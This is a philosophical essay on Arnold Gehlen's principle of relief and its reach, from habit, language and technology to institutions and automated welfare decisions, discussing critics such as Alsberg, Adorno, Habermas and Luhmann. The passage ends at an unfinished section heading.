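# Arnold Gehlen's Principle of Relief (Entlastung) in Technology and Thought

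## What Gehlen meant by relief, and the theory of human nature behind it

Relief (in German *Entlastung*, also translated as unburdening or exoneration) is the central principle in the work of Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a German philosopher and sociologist. It occurs when a habit, word, tool or institution takes over effort, attention or decisions that a person would otherwise have to supply each time, freeing the person for something else. Gehlen thought that human beings depend on relief from the first months of life, and he used the idea to explain perception, speech, law, marriage and machines. Waller's *Leben in Entlastung* (2017) treats action, understood as relief that people bring about by their own activity, as the basis of everything Gehlen wrote on human nature.

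Gehlen's main book, *Der Mensch* (1940; in English *Man: His Nature and Place in the World*), belongs to philosophical anthropology, a German movement that used biology as well as philosophy to say what a human being is. Its two founding works, by Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner, appeared in 1928. Gehlen joined the Nazi party in 1933, and as Klinger (1997) recounts in *Zucht und Leistung*, he began his rise that spring, aged 29, by standing in for professors whom the regime had dismissed. Klinger reads the anthropology that followed as that of the Nazi leader state. After the war Gehlen became one of West Germany's best-known conservative sociologists. This history is a reason to examine closely any step from what humans need to how much order they ought to accept, though it doesn't settle whether the principle of relief is true.

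### The deficient being

Gehlen came to the idea of relief through a decision about method. European philosophers since Descartes had divided the human being into body and mind, and Gehlen thought that centuries of work on how the two connect had produced nothing convincing. Scheler had only moved the dividing line. In a 1957 lecture printed in *Anthropologische Forschung*, Gehlen explains that he therefore looked for a theme that avoided the mind–body question and that an empirical science could handle. He chose action, meaning activity that changes nature to suit human purposes, and acknowledged the influence of American pragmatism.

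Gehlen kept Scheler's comparison with animals and his notion of world-openness, the idea that humans are open to impressions of any kind, including useless or harmful ones. He illustrates this with a wood where a spider, a magpie and a deer live side by side. Each species notices only what bears on its own life (shelter, mates, enemies, prey) and responds to it with inborn accuracy. Apart from the trees, the three notice hardly any of the same things. A human in the same wood has no such filter.

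In the passages of *Der Mensch* that Ebnother (2025) quotes in *Arnold Gehlen*, Gehlen writes that humans have no natural protection against the weather, no organs for attack or defence and no build suited to flight. Most animals have sharper senses, and human children need care for an unusually long time. He called such a creature a deficient being (*Mängelwesen*). He credited the idea to Johann Gottfried Herder, who wrote in the eighteenth century of man's "gaps and shortcomings" compared with animals, although the word *Mängelwesen* does not occur in Herder's essay. Gehlen also drew on the zoologist Adolf Portmann, who held that human babies are, in effect, normally born premature, and on the theory that human adults keep features that other primates lose before birth.

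Human instincts are just as deficient. *Anthropologie und Ethik bei Arnold Gehlen* (Beller, 2010) describes an instinct as a combination of an inherited movement, a mechanism that releases the movement at the right stimulus, and a drive. Humans have lost all three, though not to the same degree. A newborn can carry out almost no ordered movement, and nothing it sees triggers a set response. Its impulses have no fixed objects and exceed what the moment requires. Gehlen spoke of a flood of stimuli from outside and a surplus of impulses from within.

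Such an animal cannot live in nature without changing it. It has to make weapons, shelter and food, and to cooperate. Gehlen called the nature it remakes in this way culture, its "second nature". The same lack that forces people to act also lets them act well. Where no instinct has fixed a movement, practice can shape it for almost any purpose, and because no inborn interests direct what people look at, they can take an interest in anything they see. Relief is Gehlen's name for the way humans turn their "fundamental handicaps into opportunities for survival", in the English wording that Ebnother cites.

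### From the key in the lock to the word

Gehlen devotes the eighth chapter of the introduction to *Der Mensch* (1955 edition) to the principle, and the chapter's title links the "law of relief" to the role of consciousness. The two belong together because, in Gehlen's formulation, movement, perception and intellect drive one another to higher levels until a person can control action with foresight, which requires that consciousness have room. *Tendenz auf mehr Leben* (Nielsen, 2023) describes two obstacles to this, the pressure of immediate impressions and the endless ways of responding to them. A person has to get free of that pressure and direct behaviour into lasting, unambiguous tracks. Most of this happens in earliest childhood, before speech.

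The basic unit of the work is the action circle (*Handlungskreis*), a term Gehlen adapted from the physician Viktor von Weizsäcker. Beller gives Gehlen's example of a key that will not turn. The person jiggles the key, feels the lock resist, shifts the pressure and tries again until the lock springs open. The person corrects each movement by feeling whether it works, without thinking out the right one beforehand, and the lock supplies half of the information. Gehlen called this way of dealing with objects "communicative" because the object responds to every push.

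Infants repeat such circles throughout the day, and what they learn becomes part of what they see. A child who has handled enough cups can tell at a glance, without using their hands, that a cup is smooth and heavy and will hold water. On Gehlen's account, all adults built up their visible world through touch in this way, although they now experience it as simply seeing.

Repetition turns a successful circle into a habit, which then runs without conscious attention. Nielsen quotes Gehlen's claim in *Der Mensch* that human beings have no unconscious existence, only one that has *become* unconscious. Unlike an animal's instinct, a human habit once needed full attention, which is why Gehlen can treat habits as substitutes that humans make for the instincts they lack. For support, he also quoted the physiologist R. Wagner's remark that the cerebral cortex frees itself from everyday tasks for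 rarer demands.

Language carries the transfer further. Touch requires an object to be in the hand and sight requires it to be in view, but one person can tell another about an object that is miles away or long gone. Gehlen adds that to name a thing is already to have dealt with it. People have to respond to an impression somehow, and saying the word is the response that takes the least effort and lets them hold back the action. Speech is an activity, yet it changes nothing in the world of things, and Gehlen regards this as the condition of all theory. People can go through a situation in words first and then act on the point that matters.

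Gehlen knew this was an unusual view of language and named only one ally, the researcher A. A. Grünbaum, who had written on aphasia and movement. Grünbaum observed that small children discharge excitement in explosive movements of the whole body, and that these outbursts decline as the urge to speak grows. The observation fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since both changes may depend on something else in the child's development. By Gehlen's own account, Grünbaum was also thinking more of the release of energy than of dealing with a situation.

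### A learner driver

Suppose someone is learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox. In the first lesson she lets the clutch up too fast and the engine stalls. She tries again more slowly, feels the car begin to pull, gives it a little more fuel and rolls forward. As with the key in the lock, she feels the result of each movement and adjusts the next one to it. This leaves her almost no attention for the street, so the instructor watches it for her. Some months later she can work the clutch without thinking about it, though she couldn't easily say how, and she keeps her eyes on the road. When she passes a sign for a sharp bend, she slows down before she can see the curve. The sign is a symbol that relieves her of having to wait for the curve itself to come into view.

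The story contains two claims that Gehlen tends to treat as one. The first is that relief saves effort, so practised driving takes less attention than unpractised driving. This is close to what people mean by a habit, and an experimenter could test it by giving novices and experienced drivers a second task while driving. The second is that the saved capacity serves higher tasks, in this case reading the traffic. This does not follow from the first, because the experienced driver can give her spare attention to the cyclist ahead, to a quarrel with her passenger, or to nothing much. Wagner's remark joins both claims in one sentence with the word "for".

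Gehlen does have a reason for joining them, which is the surplus of impulses. Energy that a task no longer absorbs remains and needs another outlet. Beller observes that a skill, once mastered, raises new challenges that people take up for pleasure rather than need, and suggests that humans load themselves with burdens partly to enjoy getting rid of them. This makes it likely that freed capacity will be put to some use. Whether that use is a higher one depends on the person and the occasion, which the theory of impulses does not cover.

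A passenger is relieved of the work of driving even more completely than the driver is. But the driver went through the action circle before the relief came, so if the car behaves oddly, she can turn her attention back to her feet. A passenger who never learned to drive can't do this. Gehlen uses the word "relief" for both cases.

### Alsberg's objection

Paul Alsberg, a German physician and philosopher, published *Das Menschheitsrätsel* ("The Riddle of Humanity") in 1922, eighteen years before *Der Mensch*. In *Rethinking Alsberg*, De Stefano cites Gehlen but largely sides with Alsberg, whose ideas he applies to digital technology and large language models. He draws from Alsberg's book a problem for every theory of human deficiency. An animal so badly equipped would have died out before it could invent anything, but if its surroundings were mild enough for it to survive anyway, nothing would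 have driven it to invent tools. Gehlen comes close to conceding the first point when he writes in *Der Mensch* that under natural conditions, among dangerous predators, man "would long ago have died out".

Alsberg reversed the order of cause and effect. All other animals adapt with their bodies, by growing claws, fur or wings. The ancestors of humans once did too, but then they began to adapt by means outside the body. He called this principle body-liberation (*Körperausschaltung*, literally "switching off the body"). When someone drives in a post with a hammer, the hand still has to work the hammer, but the hammer does the work of the fist, and the better the tool, the less the organ has to do. Over many generations, organs whose work had been taken over by tools regressed. On this view, the thin hair and weak teeth that Gehlen listed as the human starting position resulted from a long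 history of tool use.

Alsberg's account also has a gap, since it does not explain why a well-adapted animal would pick up a tool at all. In *Das Fluchttier, das zum Stein griff und Mensch wurde*, von Kalckreuth suggests on Alsberg's behalf that the species may have been well adapted, but that a single animal or a small group was trapped and threw a stone at its attackers. Alsberg did regard the thrown stone as the first tool. Stone-throwing would then have had to pass from one generation to the next, which presupposes some capacity for learning and some social life. Von Kalckreuth notes that Alsberg seems to have said nothing about this.

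Gehlen's best reply is that he never described a stage in prehistory. In the 1950 revision of *Der Mensch* he insisted that "deficient being" expresses a comparison with animals and is "not a concept of real substance". He also held that there have never been natural humans, living without weapons, fire, prepared food or cooperation. If so, our ancestors were never helpless animals who had yet to invent anything, and Alsberg's objection does not apply. Weak bodies and strong tools could have developed together, with each small gain in technique allowing humans to survive with slightly weaker bodies, and that weakness making the technique harder to give up. Gehlen's later views are closer to this account. Beller, who tested the deficiency thesis against recent biology and found it untenable, reports that Gehlen accepted much of the biologists' criticism and gave up his rejection of evolutionary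 theory, though he never worked the changes systematically into his main book. With those changes, his theory describes humans as animals adapted to living in society and culture.

The reply conflicts, however, with Gehlen's causal claim that man acts "because he is unspecialised". If the deficiency is only a manner of speaking, it cannot explain why people act, make tools or need relief. Gehlen cannot treat it as both a mere comparison and an explanation, and treating it as a comparison is safer.

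If Alsberg is right, Gehlen's account of how relief works still holds almost unchanged, because the examples of the key, the habit and the word don't depend on how the species began. Alsberg even gave language the same function. To explain his view, von Kalckreuth constructs an example in which one member of a group sees a dangerous animal and tells the others, who can flee without having looked for themselves. Plessner regarded Alsberg's idea of body-liberation as an earlier form of Gehlen's principle. Gehlen does not cite Alsberg in *Der Mensch*, but elsewhere he called him a brilliant outsider and pointed to what they had in common.

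The idea that relief repairs a defect people are born with is untenable. Much of the urgency in Gehlen's later writing depends on it, especially his argument that such an unstable creature needs firm institutions. Instead, relief may create some of the need it then serves, because handing a task to something outside the body may weaken the organ that used to perform it. Gehlen's principle did not account for this. The objection does not apply to habit, since a practised skill stays in the person, but it does apply to tools and to being carried as a passenger.

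It is not clear how far relief weakens human abilities. De Stefano writes that when people hand a function to an artefact, the matching capacity "tends to atrophy", but his examples at that point are weak jaws, sparse hair, poor night vision and slow running, which are changes in a species over an immense time. A person who loses an ability through disuse, or never acquires it, does so within one life and by a different process, so evidence for one kind of loss is not yet evidence for the other. Von Kalckreuth draws the corresponding distinction in Alsberg's theory between a tool's relief of an organ, which can happen in a single act, and body-liberation, which describes only a long development.

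### The reach of the theory

Gehlen wanted philosophy to count as an empirical science, so it is fair to judge his theory as one. Biologists can test its claims about anatomy and instinct, and those claims have fared badly. The theory's strength is that it identifies one pattern in things that different disciplines study separately, from an infant's grasp to a legal form, and supplies questions that anyone can ask about a new case: what has taken over the effort, whether the person ever had the ability, and what the freed capacity is for.

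The pattern is not enough to judge any particular arrangement. Waller points out that if humans are the beings who must make their own world, one could say they have done so wherever they manage to live. Gehlen's pessimism about the modern age therefore needs premises beyond the idea that humans are deficient beings. Critics whom Beller discusses point to the same weakness, arguing that if stability is what counts, any order that stabilises looks justified. The theory also cannot be used to predict how much attention a given habit or device saves, or whether the ability behind it will fade, so both have to be measured.

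## Gehlen's account of technology: from the tool to the automatic machine

A device may relieve people of a task without leaving them with a skill, as habit does. Gehlen gave his fullest account of devices in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), published in English in 1980 as *Man in the Age of Technology*. It expanded a shorter book of 1949 and became his best seller, with 15 printings and 106,000 copies by the year of his death, according to Morat's review essay *Der lange Schatten der Kulturkritik* (2009). Its first readers had reason to be uneasy, because the first German nuclear reactor started up in 1957 and many people feared that automatic machines would replace them. Liggieri's *Between Technology and "Humans"* (2023) traces the book to lectures Gehlen gave in 1953 to the Association of German Engineers, at a conference on how technology was changing human beings. Gehlen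 argued that the automatic machine continues something people have done since the first stone tools.

### Replacing, strengthening and sparing the organs

Gehlen again starts from the idea of humans as deficient beings and names earlier writers, including Alsberg, who had derived the need for technology from the body's shortcomings. He then distinguishes three principles of technology. In organ replacement, a device supplies something the body lacks. Weapons make up for humans' lack of natural ones, and fire makes up for their lack of fur. Organ strengthening increases a power the body already has, as when a stone in the hand hits harder than the bare fist. The hammer, the microscope and the telephone are other examples. Organ relief spares the body work, as when a wheeled wagon removes the need to drag loads. The aeroplane combines all three, since it replaces the wings humans lack, flies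 better than any animal, and carries passengers over enormous distances without effort on their part.

Thies, in *So viel Seele war nie*, reads the principles as steps that lead logically to the brain, which makes the computer the culmination of technology. Gehlen's wording is looser, since he places strengthening beside replacement from the outset. He also uses relief in two ways, as one principle among three and, a few pages later, as the key to technical development as a whole. The wider use is hard to reconcile with his own examples. A microscope lets people see what no eye could see before, rather than sparing the eye work. Nor did the aeroplane relieve people of crossing oceans by their own strength, since nobody had been doing that.

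Gehlen is more convincing when he argues that technology is inventive. Ernst Kapp, who founded the modern philosophy of technology in 1877, had explained tools as unconscious copies of the body, with the hammer modelled on the forearm and fist. Gehlen replies that the oldest and most decisive inventions had no model in nature. Nothing in nature turns on an axle, shoots like a bow or makes fire by drilling wood into wood. He adds that over time people replaced organic things of every kind, substituting metal and concrete for wood, aniline for plant dyes, and coal and oil for muscle. He takes his explanation from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that the human intellect understands lifeless matter well and living things poorly.

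### Magic and the attraction of automatic processes

Gehlen didn't think usefulness could explain all of this. For most of their history people had only simple tools, and they relied on magic, which he calls a "supernatural technique", for what tools could not do. They performed rites to bring rain when it failed, to ward off eclipses, which they saw as bad omens, and to help the crops along at exact times of the year. Gehlen thinks all these practices aimed to keep nature regular. A being that lives by acting needs surroundings it can count on, and in a changing world nothing is more stable than a process that keeps repeating. People also imagined the magical force as a kind of mechanism that started when someone repeated the right formula exactly and then produced its effect automatically.

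Magic relieved people of fear and helplessness, and it could do so even when no rain came. Gehlen accepts this when he writes that an imaginary power over nature satisfied people for tens of thousands of years. This relief differs in kind from the wagon's, because a rite reduces worry but takes effort rather than saving it. Feeling relieved by a technique is therefore poor evidence that it works.

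Gehlen argues that clocks, engines and rotating machines later satisfied the same taste for repetition. His best example is the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries. He claims that none of them expected any practical benefit and that all were fascinated by a machine that runs back into itself. He gives no evidence for "none", and a wheel that never stopped would have been an obvious way to drive a mill. The automata of the eighteenth century support him better, because they relieved no one of drudgery. Liggieri and Tamborini (2021), in *Organismus und Technik*, recall Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player and the writing and drawing figures of the Jaquet-Droz family of watchmakers.

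Gehlen explains the attraction by what he calls resonance. He thinks human beings are a riddle to themselves and look for an answer in nonhuman things such as gods, animals or stars. Much of what they do is also automatic, including their heartbeat, breathing, walking and practised hand movements, so they feel an affinity with regular processes outside themselves. The philosopher Günther Anders, who had published his own book on the soul in the machine age a year earlier, described the opposite feeling, a "Promethean shame" at being slower and less perfect than one's own products. Thies sides with Gehlen and points to the enthusiasm of all age groups for new technical toys. But someone can feel both, admiring a machine for the same qualities that make them feel inadequate. The automata show that people build machines for reasons other than use, but it is only a guess that a likeness to the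 heartbeat is one of those reasons.

### A flooded mine

For the history of technology, Gehlen relied on Hermann Schmidt (1894–1968), a physicist and pioneer of control engineering who had invited him to the 1953 conference. Schmidt's motto for the new age was that people, who had long tried to measure everything measurable and make the rest measurable, should now regulate everything that can be regulated and make the rest regulable. He divided technical history into three stages. With a tool, the person supplies both the physical force and the mental effort. With a power machine, the machine supplies the force. With an automaton, the person's mental effort also becomes unnecessary, and the machine alone achieves the purpose people have set.

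In a mine that keeps filling with water, miners with buckets lift the water themselves, watch its level, and judge when to start and stop. An engine-driven pump takes over the lifting, but someone still has to watch the water and switch the engine on and off. Then an engineer installs a float that starts the pump when the water reaches one mark and stops it at a lower one. The pump no longer needs an attendant, because the float has taken over the watching and switching, as the engine earlier took over the muscular work.

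Gehlen noticed that at each step people hand over something that lies deeper inside them. They start with the functions of single organs, then hand over physical force in general, and finally the action circle, which is the loop of acting, checking the result and correcting. The pump attendant performed that loop with eyes and hands, and the float now performs it without anyone. But the engineer still chose the two marks, and the owners still decided that the mine should be dry.

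In a commentary in Liggieri and Tamborini's anthology, Fehrensen, Meutgens and Zivkovic suggest adding autonomy as a fourth stage because of computers, robotics and artificial intelligence. In the mine, this might mean a system that decided for itself whether the lower galleries were worth keeping open. They ask whether people would be happy if machines relieved them of everything, including their own decisions. That question falls outside Schmidt's scheme, which takes the purpose as given.

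### Thermostats, cars and calculators

Feedback makes the automaton possible. Gehlen explains it with a hot-water tank, in which a thermometer measures the water's temperature and switches the heating current on or off accordingly, so the result of the heating determines whether it continues. He contrasts this with an ordinary car, which responds to commands from outside. German engineers call the car's kind of control *Steuerung* (steering) and the tank's *Regelung* (regulation). A self-regulating device uses a very small part of the energy flowing through it to control the rest.

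Gehlen also uses the car as an example on the other side of the contrast. He thought engineers in 1957 could easily imagine a car that steered itself and so relieved its driver. He gives this car half a sentence before moving on to the regulation of blood pressure, and doesn't ask what would happen to the driver's skill.

He also counted electronic calculators among the automatic machines. He reported that they could already solve differential and integral equations better and faster than people, and that they were becoming a source of new mathematical knowledge. He thought theoretical physics now took place as much in calculating machines as in the heads of physicists. Yet the calculator fits the scheme less neatly than the thermostat. "Mental effort" covers both having to keep checking the water, which a thermostat spares people, and having to work something out, which a calculator spares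 them. If the calculator solves an equation that no one could have solved by hand, it also strengthens an ability, much as the microscope does. The historian Martina Heßler, whom the commentary cites, holds that Gehlen kept to the classical idea of a machine as an orderly sequence of interlocking parts, whereas later engineers compared machines to the brain.

Gehlen firmly limited the comparison between machine and organism. Blood pressure follows the same pattern as the water tank. When it rises, nerves in the wall of the aorta respond, and a centre in the brain stem causes smaller vessels to widen. More blood then flows out of the aorta and the pressure falls, until the reverse process begins. Gehlen called this sameness of form isomorphism, but added that the elements that take on the form differ fundamentally. He rejected the conclusion that control engineering had shown life to be mechanical.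 He wrote that people were as far as ever from making life itself and had no technical copy of cell division.

He also thought it significant that engineers had built their regulators without knowing of the biological parallels, which were discovered only afterwards. He took this as a sign of an unconscious drive. A simpler explanation may be that the two are alike because they solve the same problem. Anything that holds a quantity steady against unpredictable disturbances, whether it evolved or was built, usually has to register that quantity and react to it.

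### Does the scheme explain anything?

Gehlen conceded that nobody can derive a particular invention from relief, and that understanding an engine takes physics and engineering. He maintained that relief does explain the direction of technology as a whole, a hidden logic that people follow consistently without being aware of it. He quoted Schmidt's claim that any group of people would go through the same development again under the same conditions.

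The wheel is Gehlen's own best counterexample to explaining technology by a need that all humans share. He notes that the ancient high civilisations of South America had complicated states and highly developed religions but never made a wheel, and so had no wagons or potter's wheels. The people there had the same unspecialised bodies as everyone else and the same loads to move, so a shared need can't explain why they lacked the wheel when others had it. Schmidt could answer that conditions were different, but then the conditions would be the explanation. A shared need also can't explain the speed of modern technology, which Gehlen himself attributes to the alliance of natural science, engineering and capitalist production.

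Neuffer (2019), in *Zwecklose Technik*, objects that a purpose as general as empowering a deficient being explains little about technology in particular. The sociologist Otto Ullrich, quoted in the commentary, goes further and attributes technology to intelligence, without assuming any deficiency. He argues that humans are specialised in their brains, which is why they can strengthen and replace their organs. Both objections apply to the claim that relief causes technical change. The three stages are more defensible as a description. They help identify exactly what a person stops doing when a new device arrives, and they suggest a rough order that a historian could check trade by trade, in which people hand over force before they hand over control.

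Inventions that create work are harder to fit into the scheme. Once an engine keeps a mine dry, the owners can dig deeper, where more water comes in, so they need bigger pumps, more fuel, and mechanics to maintain the equipment. Each bucketful of water takes less effort to remove, but the mine may employ more people than ever. Gehlen describes the same effect on a larger scale. While people depended on wood and draught animals, the slow replacement of both limited production and, eventually, population. Coal and oil removed that limit, so far more people could live, work and consume. Gehlen presents this as a liberation and doesn't subtract the new labour from the labour saved.

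A device may also come before its purpose. Gehlen observed that modern engineers, like modern artists, often take an existing technique and try out what they can do with it, with no set purpose. Neuffer builds on this kind of observation to argue that technology is more than a means and also creates purposes. If so, a device can precede the work it relieves or creates. Relief is then a common result of invention and a frequent motive for it, but Gehlen had no grounds for treating it as the law of the whole process.

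### What the apparatus takes away

Gehlen did not oppose machines. He thought every technique could serve good or evil from the start, since even the crudest hand axe was both a useful tool and a deadly weapon. Thies reports Anders's objection that the hydrogen bomb has no noble use, and adds that a device's design makes some uses more likely and others less likely.

Gehlen worried mostly about harm to character and experience. He devoted a chapter of the book to automatisms in human behaviour, with sections on the schematising of conduct and on specialisation and education. In a 1965 essay he discussed worldwide news services, which, according to the commentary, put second-hand experience between people and what they could find out for themselves. Relief here extends beyond physical effort and calculation, because it also spares people the contact with things through which, in his own theory,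 they first learned to see.

In his closing chapter, on personality, Gehlen makes the related complaint that the purpose-built arrangements of everyday life deny people the opportunity for conduct that commits them to anything, and that the more demanding mind is left isolated and powerless. He writes that culture cannot survive beside the apparatus and that people can rescue it only by carrying it into the apparatus, so he doesn't advise anyone to withdraw. He asks people to put more motives into their work than the task needs or others expect, an effort that no machine or office requires. Someone who manages this is a personality in his sense, which he defines as "an institution in a single case".

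## Institutions and automated decisions: relief from having to choose

Gehlen thought that all but a few people depend on institutions to act reliably. He explained why in *Urmensch und Spätkultur* ("Primitive Man and Late Culture", 1956), which he had wanted to publish as the second volume of *Der Mensch*. He used "institution" broadly, to mean any lasting, shared pattern of conduct that settles in advance what people are to do. He never listed the kinds of institution, but *La filosofía de las instituciones de Arnold Gehlen* (Baciero Ruiz, 2021) gathers these from his examples: marriage and the family, organised work, schooling, the state, law and even language.

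### How a practice becomes binding

Gehlen begins his account of how institutions arose with toolmaking. Someone who makes a stone knife for hunting has to set hunger aside and attend to the stone. If people in the group make knives regularly, the work becomes a habit with its own standards, and they start to do it for its own sake. Gehlen calls this the separation of motive from purpose. The knife still serves to get food, but on a given morning its maker works because a half-finished blade is lying there. Once people specialise and rely on one another's work, the habit also becomes an obligation, and the result is an institution that nobody planned or agreed to.

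This can't be true of all institutions. The philosopher Panajotis Kondylis left several thousand notes for a work on society, many of them about Gehlen, which Horst (2023) examines in *Institutionen bei Kondylis und Gehlen*. Kondylis points to Solon's reforms in Athens and to the modern state, whose founders knew quite well what they wanted.

An institution spares its members many decisions, however it began. In *Moral und Hypermoral* (1969), which Horst quotes, Gehlen writes of relief from "all too many decisions". He adds that institutions steady people's feelings, so that they don't have to grapple with questions of principle every time. Marriage is his main example. A married couple need not decide each morning whether they are still together, and their children's upbringing doesn't depend on how the parents feel that week. Gehlen even says that the relationship must "alienate" itself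 in an institution, using Marx's term for a loss to describe something beneficial.

### Needs that recede into the background

Gehlen believed he had discovered a further kind of relief, which he called background fulfilment (*Hintergrundserfüllung*). Humans look ahead, so a meal today doesn't stop them worrying about next winter. He quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that future hunger already makes man hungry. A full granary ends that worry even while nobody is eating from it. The need is met so reliably that it no longer drives what people do, and they can turn to aims that take years. A fire that never goes out, clothing, a house, and above all farming and herding have the same effect. Gehlen extends the idea to the need for company, which lasting ties satisfy without people having to seek it again and again.

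Background fulfilment, like magic, can ease worry without saving any work. Farmers, for example, may well work longer than hunters. The drawback is that people stop noticing what they depend on until it fails.

If institutions weaken, individuals have to make the decisions that institutions used to settle. Gehlen thought this had happened in the West in three steps. Christianity directed people to their inner life and stripped institutions of their divinity, the Enlightenment taught people to think of their rights more than their duties, and technical work cut them off from nature and from the finished product. He thought this left them chronically aware of themselves, with many second-hand impressions and little to act on. He held that most people cannot bear having to find the right conduct for themselves in every situation. In 1952 he called for an "anti-Rousseau" and a return to culture.

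Baciero Ruiz defends this diagnosis. He points to psychologists who recommend routines, to complaints about parents who set no limits, and to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who in the 1890s linked suicide to a lack of social regulation. This supports the modest claim that people do badly when nothing around them is settled, but leaves open how much needs settling and by which institutions. Kondylis saw that someone can accept the need for institutions in general without accepting the existing ones, and that rulers like to blur the difference. He also thought that institutions undermine themselves, because freeing people from worry releases energy for struggles over power, including over what the institutions mean. He complained that Gehlen could record the rise and fall of institutions but couldn't explain it.

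### Adorno's yes

In 1965 Gehlen debated whether sociology is a science of man on German radio with Theodor Adorno, a leading member of the Frankfurt School of critical social theory. Gehlen asked Adorno whether he really wanted to impose on everyone the burden of fundamental questions, constant reflection, and the lasting mistakes people make when they try to find their own way. Adorno said yes. He argued that as long as others relieve people of responsibility and self-determination, their happiness is an illusion that will one day burst with terrible results. He wanted people to achieve maturity (*Mündigkeit*), in Kant's sense of using one's own understanding without another's guidance.

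Gehlen called this position generous but utopian, and said that everything known about human beings contradicts it. Adorno objected that the distress that makes people seek relief is largely not inborn but comes from institutions that confront them as an alien and overwhelming power. He said that people flee for shelter to the power that harms them, like a child who runs back to the lap of the mother who drove it out into the cold. Gehlen replied that Adorno risked making people dissatisfied with the little that the general catastrophe had left them.

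The two men disagreed about where the burden comes from, and the answer varies from case to case. Caring for a newborn is exhausting in any society, so customs that share out the night's work relieve a burden that would exist anyway. But if a jobseeker can't cope with an agency's forms and gratefully lets its adviser fill them in, the agency is relieving a burden it created. Gehlen's reply is strong against the demand that everybody decide everything, but weak in the jobseeker's case, where it would be better to shorten the forms.

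The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already criticised the theory in a 1958 encyclopaedia article. As Saage (2013) recounts in *Anthropologischer Revisionismus?*, Habermas objected that Gehlen took an early stage of society, in which harsh discipline may have been necessary for survival, and declared it the human condition. Habermas argued that this opened the way to an authoritarian state under modern conditions. Saage agrees that Gehlen should have treated the amount of repression as variable, but doubts that history moves as dependably towards freedom as Habermas seemed to assume, and cites the concentration camps and the Gulag.

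Habermas also admired many of Gehlen's observations, and he later gave law a similar role. Baciero Ruiz quotes his view that law can compensate for the weaknesses of a demanding morality, which leaves people unsure what to do and poorly motivated to do it. But for Habermas, citizens should be able to see themselves as having made the law they obey. This suggests a position between Gehlen's and Adorno's, in which people can stay mature while a rule spares them a decision, provided they can understand the rule and help change it.

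### From habit to scarce attention

Gehlen's idea entered English-language sociology mainly through Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which names him and Plessner as sources for its view of human nature. Berger and Luckmann credit Gehlen with the point that habit narrows choice. There may be a hundred ways to build a canoe out of matchsticks, but habit reduces them to one, which frees the builder to think about something else. They add that two people who set up a routine remember that they could have done things differently, but their children see it as simply the way things are. The children may therefore not realize that there was ever a choice.

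Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist who had worked as a civil servant, learned of the idea through Helmut Schelsky, Gehlen's student and former assistant. Carrigan's *The humanistic roots of systems theory* follows a textbook by Hans Joas and Wolfgang Knöbl in tracing Luhmann's systems theory back to Gehlen. In a sentence the textbook quotes, which doesn't mention Gehlen, Luhmann writes that the human attention span is "unalterably meagre", so only systems can make people more efficient. A system, such as an office or a court, deals with a small part of an endlessly complicated world and ignores the rest. Luhmann broadened Gehlen's question of what an unstable creature needs in order to live with itself and others into the question of how any system copes with complexity. Relief can therefore go to an organization instead of a person, as when an office reduces the demands on its own attention by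 requiring more from citizens.

In 1966 Luhmann published *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("Law and Automation in Public Administration"). A later chapter on the book, *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966*, credits him with knowing a surprising amount about computers. Law connects to computing through what he called a conditional program, a legal rule of the form "if these facts are present, take this decision". Officials had worked through such programs long before they had machines to do so. Luhmann didn't exaggerate the prospects of automating public offices. In *Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, a shorter text from the same year, he wondered whether later generations would name the age after the bomb, the pill or automation, and thought that if they chose automation, they would hardly be thinking of public offices.

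Wendt (2025), in *Understanding digital agency*, treats Luhmann's "program" as anticipating the digital age. He argues that organisations have always worked by sparing their members too many decisions, and that automation goes further because it amounts to "deciding to no longer decide". Wendt cites Gehlen on the modern belief in progress but does not draw on him for this argument.

### One claim, three procedures

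Suppose a cleaner with irregular earnings applies for help with her rent. At first the law requires only that she be "in need". A benefits officer reads her papers, asks about her hours and her sick mother, and decides. Only his experience spares him the effort of weighing the case. The cleaner has no rule to look up, but she can tell him whatever seems important to her and he can take it into account. If he refuses her, she knows who made the decision. She also has to hope that he isn't tired or prejudiced.

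Then parliament sets a limit, and anyone earning less than 1,200 euros a month receives the benefit. The officer now only has to check figures. The cleaner gains too, because she can read the rule and work out the result at home instead of having to win him over. She can also point out a mistake in the sums, appeal, or join a campaign to raise the limit. It is clear that the officer answers for the sums and parliament for the limit. If she earns five euros too much, the officer has to refuse her even if he thinks the result is unjust. Under this rule, Gehlen's relief and Adorno's maturity are compatible, at least for people with the time and confidence to use their rights. A computer can apply the rule almost unchanged. German law allows such administrative decisions to be fully automated only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion.

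In the third version, the agency buys a scoring system that compares each claim with thousands of past ones and estimates how likely the claimant is to be overpaid. If the score is above 70, the officer stops the payment and demands more documents. He no longer has to choose whom to investigate, and he doesn't need a reason of his own for investigating the cleaner. When parliament wrote the income limit, somebody had to decide what should count and say so. Now the agency chooses the past cases, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, and a statistical procedure then sets the weights. The cleaner can correct a wrong address, but she can hardly object that irregular wages count against her if neither she nor the officer knows that they do. When she complains, the officer can point to the score, the agency can point to the officer, and the developer can point out that it promised only an estimate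 in its contract.

The hidden weights cause more of the difficulty than the machine does. A score that added up five published points would be a slightly longer rule, and she could contest it as she could the income limit.

Austria's employment service developed such a system, AMAS, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation from the German e-government centre NEGZ, reports that an Austrian court held AMAS to be outside this restriction because it assisted a human decision. Under the safeguards the presentation lists, advisers must discuss the score with the jobseeker and record any disagreement, and the service must watch for advisers who routinely adopt the scores. The last safeguard is the most relevant here. If Gehlen is right about habit, an adviser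 who finds the score reasonable a few hundred times will stop weighing it, and the human decision the court relied on will become a formality.

NEGZ also reports that authorities in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein must classify a system as assistance, delegation or autonomous decision, and that a human must take over when a case has special circumstances. This is sensible, but someone has to notice those circumstances first, and the officer who talked to the cleaner heard about her mother because he asked.

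Supporters of automation answer that it gives officials more time for such conversations. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) write in *Germany*, a survey of that country's law, that technology lets civil servants concentrate on unusual cases that call for judgement and empathy. It may, but as with the practised driver's spare attention, the time saved can be used in other ways, and a ministry could instead employ fewer officials.

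### Who answers for the result

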